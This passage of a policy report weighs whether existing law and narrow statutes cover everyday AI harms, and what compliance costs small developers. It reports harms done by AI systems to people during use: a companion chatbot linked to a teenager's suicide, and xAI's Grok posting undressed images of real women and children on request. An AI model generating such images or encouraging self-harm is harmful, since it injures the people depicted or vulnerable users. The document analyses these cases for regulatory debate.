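The spread of dangerous abilities therefore gives legislators a reason to regulate below the threshold, though mostly through targeted measures. They could require tests of specialised biology models whatever their size, or let a regulator designate a small model that proves unusually good at hacking. Pilz and colleagues also suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. None of these measures would require the twelve-person hiring firm to do anything, and auditing its tool would not hinder ransomware attacks.

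## Everyday harms and the reach of existing law

People who want no new rules below a capability threshold rely on existing law to deal with harm from ordinary systems, as Google does when it opposes new rules that overlap with current statutes. Four cases test whether existing law is enough, involving an Australian welfare agency, a seller of hiring software, a companion chatbot and an image generator.

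### False debts in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover what it thought were social security overpayments. A program took a person's income over many months from tax records, divided it evenly into fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and lived on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over 26 fortnights, those earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would count A$1,000 as unreported income in every fortnight on benefits, and the person would have to prove otherwise.

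Australia's Robodebt scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people (Carney, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2026). It could raise 20,000 debts in a week, about as many as staff had previously calculated by hand in a year. Some people went without food and some died by suicide (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026).

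Stopping the scheme did not require an AI statute. Social security law already required evidence that a person owed the money, and average income does not show what someone earned in a given fortnight. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in November 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action, reduced to zero the debts that were based on averaging, and apologised, according to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024).

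Compensation took much longer. The first settlement paid A$112 million, but a royal commission later uncovered information that the settlement had not taken into account. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. The money should arrive before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, so someone who received a false debt in 2016 would have waited ten years.

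Very few victims challenged their debts successfully on their own. Carney calculates that only one debt in 2,000 reached external review. A person first had to go through internal review, and officials could avoid scrutiny by not issuing a formal "decision" that anyone could appeal. When the government lost at the first level of the tribunal, it did not appeal, which kept the rulings from becoming widely known. Even the experienced lawyers who took the scheme to the Federal Court could not find out exactly how it worked.

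Carney also imagines a scheme identical to Robodebt except that it is legal, and doubts that anything short of a change of government would have ended it under the rules of the time. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on existing law. The court could act only once someone had shown that averaging broke a particular statute, and a lawful program with a bad formula could have wrongly accused just as many people.

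The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell people when they automate decisions, explain the process in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek review. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. Publishing the rules would probably have helped most, since a welfare lawyer could have spotted the flaw in the income averaging without any knowledge of computing.

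Carney is less hopeful about checks before launch. Robodebt was expected to save A$4 billion or more, and a government expecting savings that large has every reason to keep a plan quiet and treat consultation as a formality. Carney thinks a public hearing before an independent body would probably be enough protection, but governments have never seriously considered one, partly because of the cost and delay.

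The Australian Government says it accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle. It rejected a further proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, so a future government could still hide how a scheme works. A change to privacy law due to take effect on 10 December 2026 will require organisations to disclose that they use programs to make significant decisions about people, but not how those programs work.

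### Job applicants who cannot tell what rejected them

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. He says its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

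The federal laws Mobley relies on are decades old and mainly concern employers, but Workday only supplies the software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The hiring firm from the earlier examples would face the same risk, because rejected applicants could sue both it and the employer. In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

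In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. Members must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, arguing that there is "no evidence" this happened to the overwhelming majority, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027, about four years after Mobley first sued, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

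Applicants understandably lack this evidence, because employers rarely tell them which features are switched on. But Workday reasonably argues that the applicants describe the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not enabled the disputed features as from the 112 that had. If that is right, recruiters may have turned down many of the people who blame an algorithm.

A duty to notify applicants and keep records would have settled who belonged in the case. Colorado will have such a duty from January 2027. A bias test before sale might have prevented the dispute, but only if it covered the affected groups. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over did not include it. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits by sex, race and ethnicity but not by age, so a tool could pass and still reject older applicants unfairly.

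### Children and companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with AI characters on the app Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She relied mainly on product liability and negligence law, which long predate chatbots.

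The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle.

The family reached a settlement within two years of his death, much sooner than Robodebt's victims got a result. But the settlement meant that no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeal court ruled on the speech argument. The next family to sue will have to argue both points again, and other developers still do not know exactly what the law requires of them.

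In 2025, before courts had settled the matter, California Governor Newsom signed a law requiring platforms to remind users that they are talking to a chatbot. He vetoed a much stricter bill that would have banned companies from offering chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations.

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which goes further than the 2025 law without requiring that guarantee. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that legislators named the bill after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to build in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert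 the parents, and a company that fails to act could be liable.

Operators must also assess risks before they launch a chatbot, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). The bill that Lehane endorsed for OpenAI the day before required parental controls as well as age checks and audits. All these duties depend on how a model is used, regardless of its size, so a laboratory with a huge model but no companion chatbot has none of them.

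An age check could have put Setzer's account under stricter settings, and an alert could have told his mother that he was in danger, but nobody can know whether either would have saved him. An alert works only if the chatbot recognises the danger, and people in despair often speak indirectly. A small, cheap model may be worse than a frontier model at recognising what they mean.

### Sexual images of real people

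In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that they could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress the person in it. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. In January 2026 xAI restricted the feature, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened investigations under laws that govern online platforms.

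The United States already had a law against such images, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI. The act also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but that duty did not begin until May 2026. Even when it applies, thousands of people may have copied a picture before the victim finds it. A filter in the image generator would have prevented much more of the harm, at a modest cost to xAI.

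California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January, in the middle of the episode. xAI had trained models above the law's compute threshold, but the law could not help the women in the pictures because it deals only with catastrophes. Lowering the threshold would not have helped them either, since the law already covered xAI.

The EU has banned "nudifier" apps directly. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes the deal, which negotiators reached in May 2026. The ban has been in force since 2 December and covers systems that create child sexual abuse material, as well as systems that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent.

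The ban applies to companies that sell a system for this purpose, deployers that use one for it, and companies that put a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent that use. A company can violate the safety requirement before anyone makes an image. This requirement covers ordinary image generators as well as apps built for abuse, and it has no size threshold.

What counts as a reasonable measure is less clear for an open-weight image model, because users can remove the filter after downloading it. The AI Act also does not treat people acting privately as deployers, so prosecutors would need other laws against a teenager who makes a picture of a classmate at home. Some of the Grok pictures falsely showed women in bikinis, which may not count as showing their intimate parts.

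### Whether the courts and narrow laws are enough

Defenders of existing law can claim some success in all four cases. A court used ordinary social security law to stop Robodebt. Judge Lin applied old discrimination statutes to a new kind of company. Garcia obtained a settlement without a special chatbot law, and platform regulators could investigate X at once. Where the law left gaps, legislators passed rules for particular harms without licensing every developer. Robodebt also gives defenders of existing law an argument against imposing broad duties in advance, because a government determined to save money might have written itself a favourable risk assessment.

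Critics reply that most victims never learn that a machine was involved, or learn too little to act. Two of the cases strongly support this. Many people with Robodebt debts eventually learned that a computer had produced them, but the government hid the method, and almost none of the debts reached an outside tribunal. In Mobley's case, thousands of people have joined a lawsuit without being able to show that the software ever scored them.

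Liability is a more realistic remedy in the other two cases because there is evidence to show a lawyer. A parent can find the conversations on a child's phone, and a woman who sees a fake picture of herself knows that someone made it, even if she cannot identify who. But a lawsuit may still come too late, especially after a death.

Visible harms also led to new protections more quickly. California passed chatbot laws in two successive years, and the EU agreed on its ban within five months of the Grok episode. In the same period, Colorado repealed its impact assessments for hiring and other important decisions, and the EU postponed its rules on hiring tools. Carney reports that the Australian government dropped its plan for a separate AI law to rely on existing protections instead.

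Lobbying and the greater complexity of the hiring rules help explain that difference. Sympathy for identifiable victims probably mattered too. If so, relying on legislators to fix each problem as it appears will work better for deepfakes than for unexplained job rejections, because hidden harms rarely become scandals.

The new statutes also weaken the claim that existing law is sufficient. SB 1119 requires risk assessments before launch, and the EU's ban requires safeguards before anyone complains. Anyone who supports both laws accepts that liability after the fact is not enough for at least some ordinary AI. They can still oppose similar duties for other uses, but they need a reason specific to each use, such as high compliance costs or a small risk of harm.

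Mobley's case supports notice and record-keeping in hiring more strongly than it supports testing before sale. Publishing the rules for official decisions matters more than asking an agency to assess itself.

### Harms that grow with capability and harms that do not

A capability threshold works best against harms that a more capable model makes much worse. The table sorts the four everyday harms and two of the dangers that frontier laws address by how much a more capable model worsens each one.

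| Harm | What a more capable model changes | What else determines the damage |
|---|---|---|
| False benefit debts | Little, and it might make fewer mistakes | The formula, the number of people and how easily they can appeal |
| Discrimination in hiring | The effect could go either way | The training data and how far employers rely on the scores |
| Companion chatbots harming minors | More convincing conversation, but better recognition of distress | Users' ages, time spent and safeguards |
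| Sexual deepfakes | Little once the pictures look real | Price, ease of use and filters |
| Cyberattacks | More flaws found and longer attacks completed | How well the targets defend themselves |
| Biological weapons | Better advice for people without expertise | Access to materials and laboratory skill |

Robodebt is a clear example of a harm that has little to do with capability. Its central calculation was simple division, which spread a person's income evenly across fortnights even though casual workers' earnings vary. The damage came from applying this bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people and making them disprove the result. A frontier model might have flagged the error, but a government determined to collect the money could have ignored the warning.

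Deepfakes depended on capability at first, because early image generators could not produce a convincing picture of a particular person, but small models now can. As with cloned voices, a better model adds little to the harm once the result is convincing, and lower prices and simpler apps do more to spread it.

Companion chatbots are harder to classify. A more capable chatbot could build a stronger attachment and give more detailed advice on self-harm, but it could also be better at recognising a child in trouble and refusing dangerous requests. Even a modest model can hold a teenager's attention for hours, so a threshold that exempted them would leave many children unprotected.

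Discrimination also depends partly on what the model can do. A system that understands an application well may judge it more fairly than one that counts keywords, but it may also infer the applicant's age or ethnicity from subtle clues. Neither possibility implies that hiring tools become dangerous above a certain amount of training compute. A regulator would learn more by comparing how a tool scores different groups.

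All these harms grow with the number of people affected. Carney describes a separate Australian error, in which computer systems assigned earnings to the wrong payment fortnights and produced at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. Most were small, but they accumulated over long periods. Carney therefore objects to ranking welfare systems by risk at all, since an official might consider each small error harmless.

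That objection is slightly overstated, because a regulator could count the people affected as well as the money lost in each decision. But it applies to any law that exempts a system for being simple. Robodebt would have met a threshold based on the number of people assessed each year, but not one based on computing power.

Even a law covering all AI might have missed Robodebt. Carney quotes an Australian Senate committee's definition of AI as a system that produces its results "without explicit programming". Robodebt's programmers wrote its rules explicitly, so by that definition it was not AI. A law meant to protect people from similar schemes would have to cover automated decisions in general, including those a spreadsheet could make.

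## What rules cost small developers

A law broad enough to have covered Robodebt would also apply to thousands of small software companies. Opponents of such laws say these companies could not afford to comply. Whether they could depends on how much each duty costs, which few people have measured, and on how much that cost varies with company size.

### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small firm

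A fixed cost stays about the same however much a company sells, so it takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. The $200,000 audit from the earlier example would take 10% of annual revenue at a firm with $2 million in sales and 0.02% at one with $1 billion. If the smaller firm normally keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, the audit would use up all of that profit.

Even among large models, compliance would also take a larger share of the investment in smaller ones. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the strictest draft rules for general-purpose models then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. These would cost about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4 million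 for one trained with 10^26. Total investment would rise much faster, from €61 million to €2 billion, so the share spent on compliance would fall from 1.34% to 0.07%.

The Future Society, which favours stricter rules, calls these costs negligible. That seems right for the companies it had in mind. But its €61 million investment estimate includes €41 million for a year's salaries, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. A developer that spent a tenth as much on staff would spend about 3.5% of its investment on compliance.

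Some duties cost more as the number of people they cover grows. Colorado's new law makes employers explain a decision to each applicant they reject, which costs an employer with 50,000 applicants far more than one with 50. The argument that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small developers is strongest for audits, management systems and legal advice.

### The dispute over the EU's estimate

The European Commission published the best-known estimate in 2021, when it proposed the AI Act. It expected the high-risk duties to add €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4%, to the cost of an average €170,000 AI system. An outside assessment, which the hiring firm's tool would not need, would add another €3,000 to €7,500. For the whole EU, the Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, assuming that 5% to 15% of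 AI applications would be high-risk.

Even €7,000 is a lot for a tiny company. By the Commission's figures, the average business with fewer than ten staff adds only €69,000 of value a year, so complying with the rules for one high-risk system could cost a tenth of that. The Commission still decided against exempting small companies, because their software can affect millions of people. It also argued that a developer pays most of the fixed costs again for each new application, so a large company gains little from having many products. But it conceded that a company with more customers can spread the cost of each product among them.

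The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that wants a narrower definition of frontier models, gave much higher estimates, saying the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025 and that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) replied that these estimates misused a study CEPS had carried out for the Commission. The €30 billion estimate seemed to apply a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI, although CEPS expected only 10% of systems to be high-risk. Correcting this alone would cut the total to about €3 billion. The 17% figure also assumed that companies were not already doing anything the Act required, such as checking their systems' accuracy.

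CEPS largely confirmed the critics' figure for small businesses. It estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The critics had probably added the top setup estimate to the first year's maintenance, which comes to about €400,000. The Commission's estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 excludes this system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had one.

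That may be true of companies that make medical devices, but probably not of a twelve-person software firm. With €2 million in revenue, the hiring firm would spend 10% to 17% of a year's revenue to set up the system and almost 4% a year to maintain it. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that a one-off cost of €400,000 would cut profits by 40% at a business with €10 million in turnover and a 10% profit margin. CEPS was right that the total cost for Europe was hugely exaggerated, but the critics had found a serious problem for small newcomers to regulated markets.

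The Commission also estimated the cost of covering every AI application, which is the closest official figure for uniform rules. It put compliance at about €3 billion in 2025, plus €1 billion to €3 billion for outside checks. Those checks would cost about €100 million if the law covered only high-risk systems. The Commission rejected the wider option partly because companies of all sizes would face "disproportionate expenditures" on systems that posed no risk.

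However, losing a product is not always a reason to drop a rule. The Commission gave the example of recruitment software that is profitable only if its developer does not have to prevent it from discriminating against women. It said the law would then put non-discrimination ahead of the lost business.

### What the 2026 amendments might save

When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, it expected savings of €297 million to €433 million a year. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) shows where they would come from:

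- About €223 million would come from ending the duty to ensure AI literacy. The Commission assumed that this duty cost each of 222,750 companies an average of €1,000.
- Another €68 million to €204 million would come from delaying the high-risk rules until technical standards were ready. The Commission assumed that complying without standards would cost 34% more.
- Public authorities would save €3.7 million through central supervision.
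- Extending small companies' privileges to small mid-caps would save €2.5 million, or €2,000 for each of 1,250 companies.
- Dropping a registration requirement would save about €150,000.

The 34% came from a survey of companies. One in five expected costs to rise by more than 80%, others chose lower ranges, and 40% gave no figure. The weighted average is 34% only if the companies that gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Among those that answered, the average is about 57%. The calculation also starts from the 2021 estimate, so it too leaves out the quality management system.

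The savings table also leaves out the change most useful to the hiring firm. The Commission expected about 7,000 more companies to qualify for a simplified quality management system but said it had no reliable evidence for calculating their savings. It is unknown whether €100,000 per company is realistic, but if each saved that much, the total would be €700 million, more than all the savings in the table.

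The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the Commission's calculation "overly simplistic" and one-sided. The final law kept weaker versions of the literacy and registration duties, so companies will save less from those changes than the Commission predicted.

Using technical standards will also cost small and medium-sized companies about €200,000 or more a year, according to *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. The article says that implementing one standard can take 6 to 12 months and that European standards bodies were planning about 35.

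### Estimates for American rules

Public cost figures for the state frontier laws are forecasts, and the closest one is for a bill that New York later weakened. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several leading language models to estimate how many hours of work the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would require. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $100 an hour, the first year would cost at most $281,000 in staff time. That is less than 0.06% of $500 million, the revenue at which the final law's heavier duties begin.

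Rinehart's estimate is a guess, since the language models had no timesheets from companies that had done the work. The bill also contained audit and testing duties that the final act lacks. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be well under 1% of a large developer's revenue. The hiring firm, which is not a frontier developer, would pay nothing.

Rules based on use reach many more small companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* describes the official estimate for California's privacy rules on automated decisions. Economists working for the state assumed that programmers would need 240 to 360 hours in the first year to set up notices and ways to opt out. That work would cost each business $21,874 to $32,810, at about $91 an hour. A separate risk assessment would take 120 hours and cost $6,768, or $17,760 if the business hired consultants at $148 an hour.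 Costs in later years would be 15% to 30% of the first year's.

Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, suspects official estimates are too low. According to AEI, two language models estimated that the risk assessment would take 400 to 580 hours instead of 120. AEI (2025) also used four models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a broad California bill on automated decisions, and got $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. That would be 10% to 30% of the hiring firm's revenue if its sales stayed flat. These estimates are too weak to settle the matter. However, California's Water Board warned that the bill might cover Excel workbooks, which suggests that a loose definition could impose costs on companies with no AI.

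The table compares the estimates with the revenue of a firm that earns 2 million in the relevant currency.

| Duty | Estimated cost | Share of revenue | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties, without a quality management system | €6,000–7,000 per system | About 0.3% | Commission analysis |
| New EU quality management system | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | 10–17%, then almost 4% | CEPS study |
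| EU technical standards | From about €200,000 a year | 10% or more | Published estimate |
| California's automated decision rules | $21,874–32,810 in the first year | 1.1–1.6% | Assumed hours and wages |
| AB 1018 | $2–6 million over ten years | 10–30% a year | Language models |

Uniform rules could therefore be anything from a nuisance to a serious threat for small developers, depending on what they require. Most small firms can afford a notice or a basic risk assessment, but they may not be able to afford a full management system.

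### What a privacy law did to apps and websites

No broad set of prior duties for AI has been in force long enough to measure its effect on small firms. The closest evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018 and applies to companies of every size.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Its economic model estimates that the law reduces app use and benefits to consumers by about a third in the long run.

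NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps fell by 47% and the number that became successful fell by more than 40%, so the loss was not limited to low-quality apps. The remaining apps became less intrusive, but the estimated loss to consumers excludes this benefit.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 popular websites used. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

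Small suppliers can lose business even if they can afford to comply. An employer worried about a new AI law may choose a hiring tool from a famous company because it looks safer. A certificate that small firms could also earn might reduce this problem.

These findings apply best to a law that covers every AI system, because almost any app handles personal data. They apply less well to the EU's high-risk rules, which don't cover most AI applications. Free apps are also unusually easy to abandon, since many earn their developers almost nothing. A firm with paying customers would have more reason to comply and stay in the market.

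### Companies that stay below the line

Exempting small companies from rules can also discourage them from growing. In France, many labour rules begin when a firm has 50 employees. Firms of that size have had to set up a works council, share profits with staff and follow extra procedures for large redundancies. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more firms just below 50 employees than just above, because some productive firms had chosen not to grow.

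"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution," a 2016 study of French labor laws that apply to firms with 50 or more employees, estimated that the laws cost a firm about as much as a 2.3% tax on its wage bill. In the study's main calculation, they cost the French economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely. Part of the loss arises because productive firms stay too small, while less productive ones keep workers who could have produced more elsewhere.

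Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen extended the work to new inventions in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023). Firms just below the threshold were less likely to innovate, and when demand for their products rose, they responded with fewer new inventions than other firms. A company with 48 employees has little reason to develop a product that would require hiring five more people. Using a model, the researchers estimated the loss at more than 5% of all French innovation.

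Colorado's original AI Act set a similar threshold for deployers at 50 employees, but the legislature repealed the act before anyone could see whether employers stopped hiring at 49. The *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026) from ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, warns that abruptly subjecting firms to full duties can discourage them from growing in the EU. The French studies support that concern where the extra duties are expensive. The EU's new threshold of 750 employees should discourage growth much less, at least as far as documentation is concerned, because staying below it saves a company only about €2,000.

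The $500 million revenue threshold in the state frontier laws is also unlikely to deter companies from growing. A developer just below it would have to give up $5 million in sales to avoid growing 1%, far more than the estimated cost of the paperwork. Compute thresholds are easier to avoid. A laboratory could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and lose almost no capability. This would do little harm to the economy, but regulators would not oversee a model nearly identical to the ones they cover.

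### Silicon Valley Bank

American bank regulation shows that setting a threshold too high can also do harm. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter oversight of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Regional banks complained that the rules treated them like Wall Street giants. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which of the stricter rules should apply to banks above $100 billion. The Fed relaxed many of those rules the following year.

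Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress to raise the threshold, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. They guaranteed all its deposits because they feared the panic would spread.

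The Federal Reserve's review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr and published that April, blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had been slow to see the problems and demand fixes, and that weaker rules and a less assertive culture had made supervision worse. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have needed more assets it could sell quickly. It would have been about 9% short of the requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, and those shortfalls might have forced it to act.

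Some people doubt that the 2018 law mattered much. The Fed already had the power to intervene and had 31 unresolved findings against the bank. Its 2022 stress test assumed falling interest rates, so a bank that failed because rates rose might have passed. The Fed was also reviewing its own mistakes, and the official who led the review favoured stricter rules. The law also eased requirements for thousands of small community banks, and no comparable disaster followed.

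The comparison between banks and AI developers works best for mid-sized developers whose models could cause a catastrophe. Such a company may look unimportant by revenue, as Silicon Valley Bank did beside JPMorgan. The comparison works poorly for the hiring firm, because a biased tool hurts applicants but the harm does not spread to other hiring tools the way a run can spread between banks. Another difference is that banks report their assets every quarter, while a regulator may know nothing about the abilities of a model below the threshold.

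Rules that tighten with size can lag behind a company's growth. Because of long transition periods, Silicon Valley Bank would not have faced its first Fed stress test until 2024, three years after it passed $100 billion in assets. California's frontier law has a shorter delay because its heavier duties depend on revenue in the previous calendar year. A laboratory whose revenue grew from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would have only the lighter duties until January 2028.

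### Softening the step

Phasing in duties is the obvious way to stop companies from limiting their growth to stay below a threshold. France now waits until a firm has had at least 50 employees for five years in a row before applying several of its rules. But a similar delay left Silicon Valley Bank under weaker rules while it tripled in size. A sensible compromise would give growing companies time to set up management systems and arrange audits, but require them to report serious incidents as soon as they cross the threshold, since that duty costs little until an incident happens.

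Legislators could also scale duties to the number of people a system affects instead of the developer's headcount. A twelve-person firm whose tool ranks two million applicants would then have to do more testing than a large company trying out a tool on 200. This fits the Commission's reason for not exempting small developers, and such a firm should have more revenue to pay for the tests.

Templates are the cheapest way to help small developers. The Commission is preparing one for assessments of fundamental rights, along with guidance on which parts of a quality management system small companies can simplify. A template saves legal fees, but a developer still has to test a hiring tool for bias. The Commission wrote in 2021 that learning the rules accounts for only a small part of the cost of compliance.

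Sandboxes give more direct help. The European Commission cites a study that found financial start-ups raised an average of 15% more capital in the two years after entering one. Regulators may have admitted companies that were already promising, so the sandbox probably didn't cause the whole increase. Places are also limited. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposal, the AI Office would set up an EU-wide sandbox from 2028, after the high-risk rules for hiring tools begin.

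Sharing compliance work lowers the fixed cost for each firm. Intellera's *An analysis of the cost of compliance with the AI Act* (2022) recommends that publicly supported innovation hubs and testing centres offer shared technical, legal and management services to small firms. If ten firms building on the same open-weight model shared a $200,000 audit of it, each would pay $20,000, or 1% of a $2 million revenue. Each would still have to test its own fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning can turn a fair base model into a biased hiring tool. The Commission expected such support to reduce small firms' costs but not eliminate them.

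Governments can also reduce the number of different rules a small firm has to follow. Companies interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) said their main difficulty was the overlap between the AI Act and other EU laws, such as those on medical devices and machinery, not the Act itself. Bommasani and colleagues call harmonising state laws critical to reducing the burden on American developers.

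## Whether federal law should stop states from regulating the rest

Congress could give developers one set of rules by overriding state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. A federal law that regulates only frontier models doesn't have to preempt state laws. If Congress only required safety frameworks from the largest developers, Colorado could still make employers explain rejections to job applicants, and California could still regulate children's chatbots. Supporters of frontier rules and of wider oversight would each get part of what they want.

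Preemption can rule out that compromise, because a federal law that puts no duties on models below a threshold can also forbid states to add their own. How much oversight is lost depends on what the law stops states from doing, and the proposals since 2025 differ widely on this.

### The moratorium and the executive order

The first proposal would have limited state AI laws without adding federal rules, even for frontier developers. In 2025 Congress considered a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would have spared laws that made AI easier to build or use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. States could not have enforced most of their AI-specific laws on hiring or lending. Negotiators cut the moratorium to five years, but the Senate voted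 99–1 in July to drop it.

Republicans were circulating similar language again by November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House science office to recommend a federal law preempting state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The White House issued recommendations in March 2026, but these cannot displace a state statute, so the question went back to Congress.

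### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its frontier rules resembled California's. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and hire a federally licensed auditor to check every six months whether they were following it and it was good enough, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Those with revenue between $50 million and $500 million would have lighter reporting duties, and those with less would have none.

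The draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model, whatever its size. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that "development" means anything a developer does or directs before deployment. States could still enforce laws on the use of AI and general laws, such as those on civil rights and product liability.

The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office says the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers of any size post a summary of their training data. It says the draft would require transparency only at the frontier, "exempting" start-ups, open-source developers and organisations with few resources. "Exempting" understates the change, because California could no longer require a summary from these developers even if its voters wanted one. The draft would also override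 part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated media and have a federal agency write voluntary standards instead.

In the hiring example, a state could still regulate use by making employers tell applicants about the tool. But the draft would probably stop it from making the twelve-person firm test the tool for bias before the first sale, because that duty governs what a developer does before deployment. A state might avoid the problem by putting the duty on the employer, but employers usually know much less than the developer about how the tool works. The Future of Privacy Forum expects similar disputes over chatbot laws that affect how a company trains or tests a model.

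The draft's main frontier duties would also expire after three years. Trahan's office says the time limit on preemption is meant to force Congress to revisit the subject. If Congress let both the duties and the preemption lapse, states could regulate development again.

Industry, civil society and labour groups objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours.

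### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations into three tiers:

- All of them must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- Those that have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years must also follow a published safety framework and have an outside audit every year.
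- Those that have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over that period must also hire a federally licensed verifier. The verifier judges whether precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

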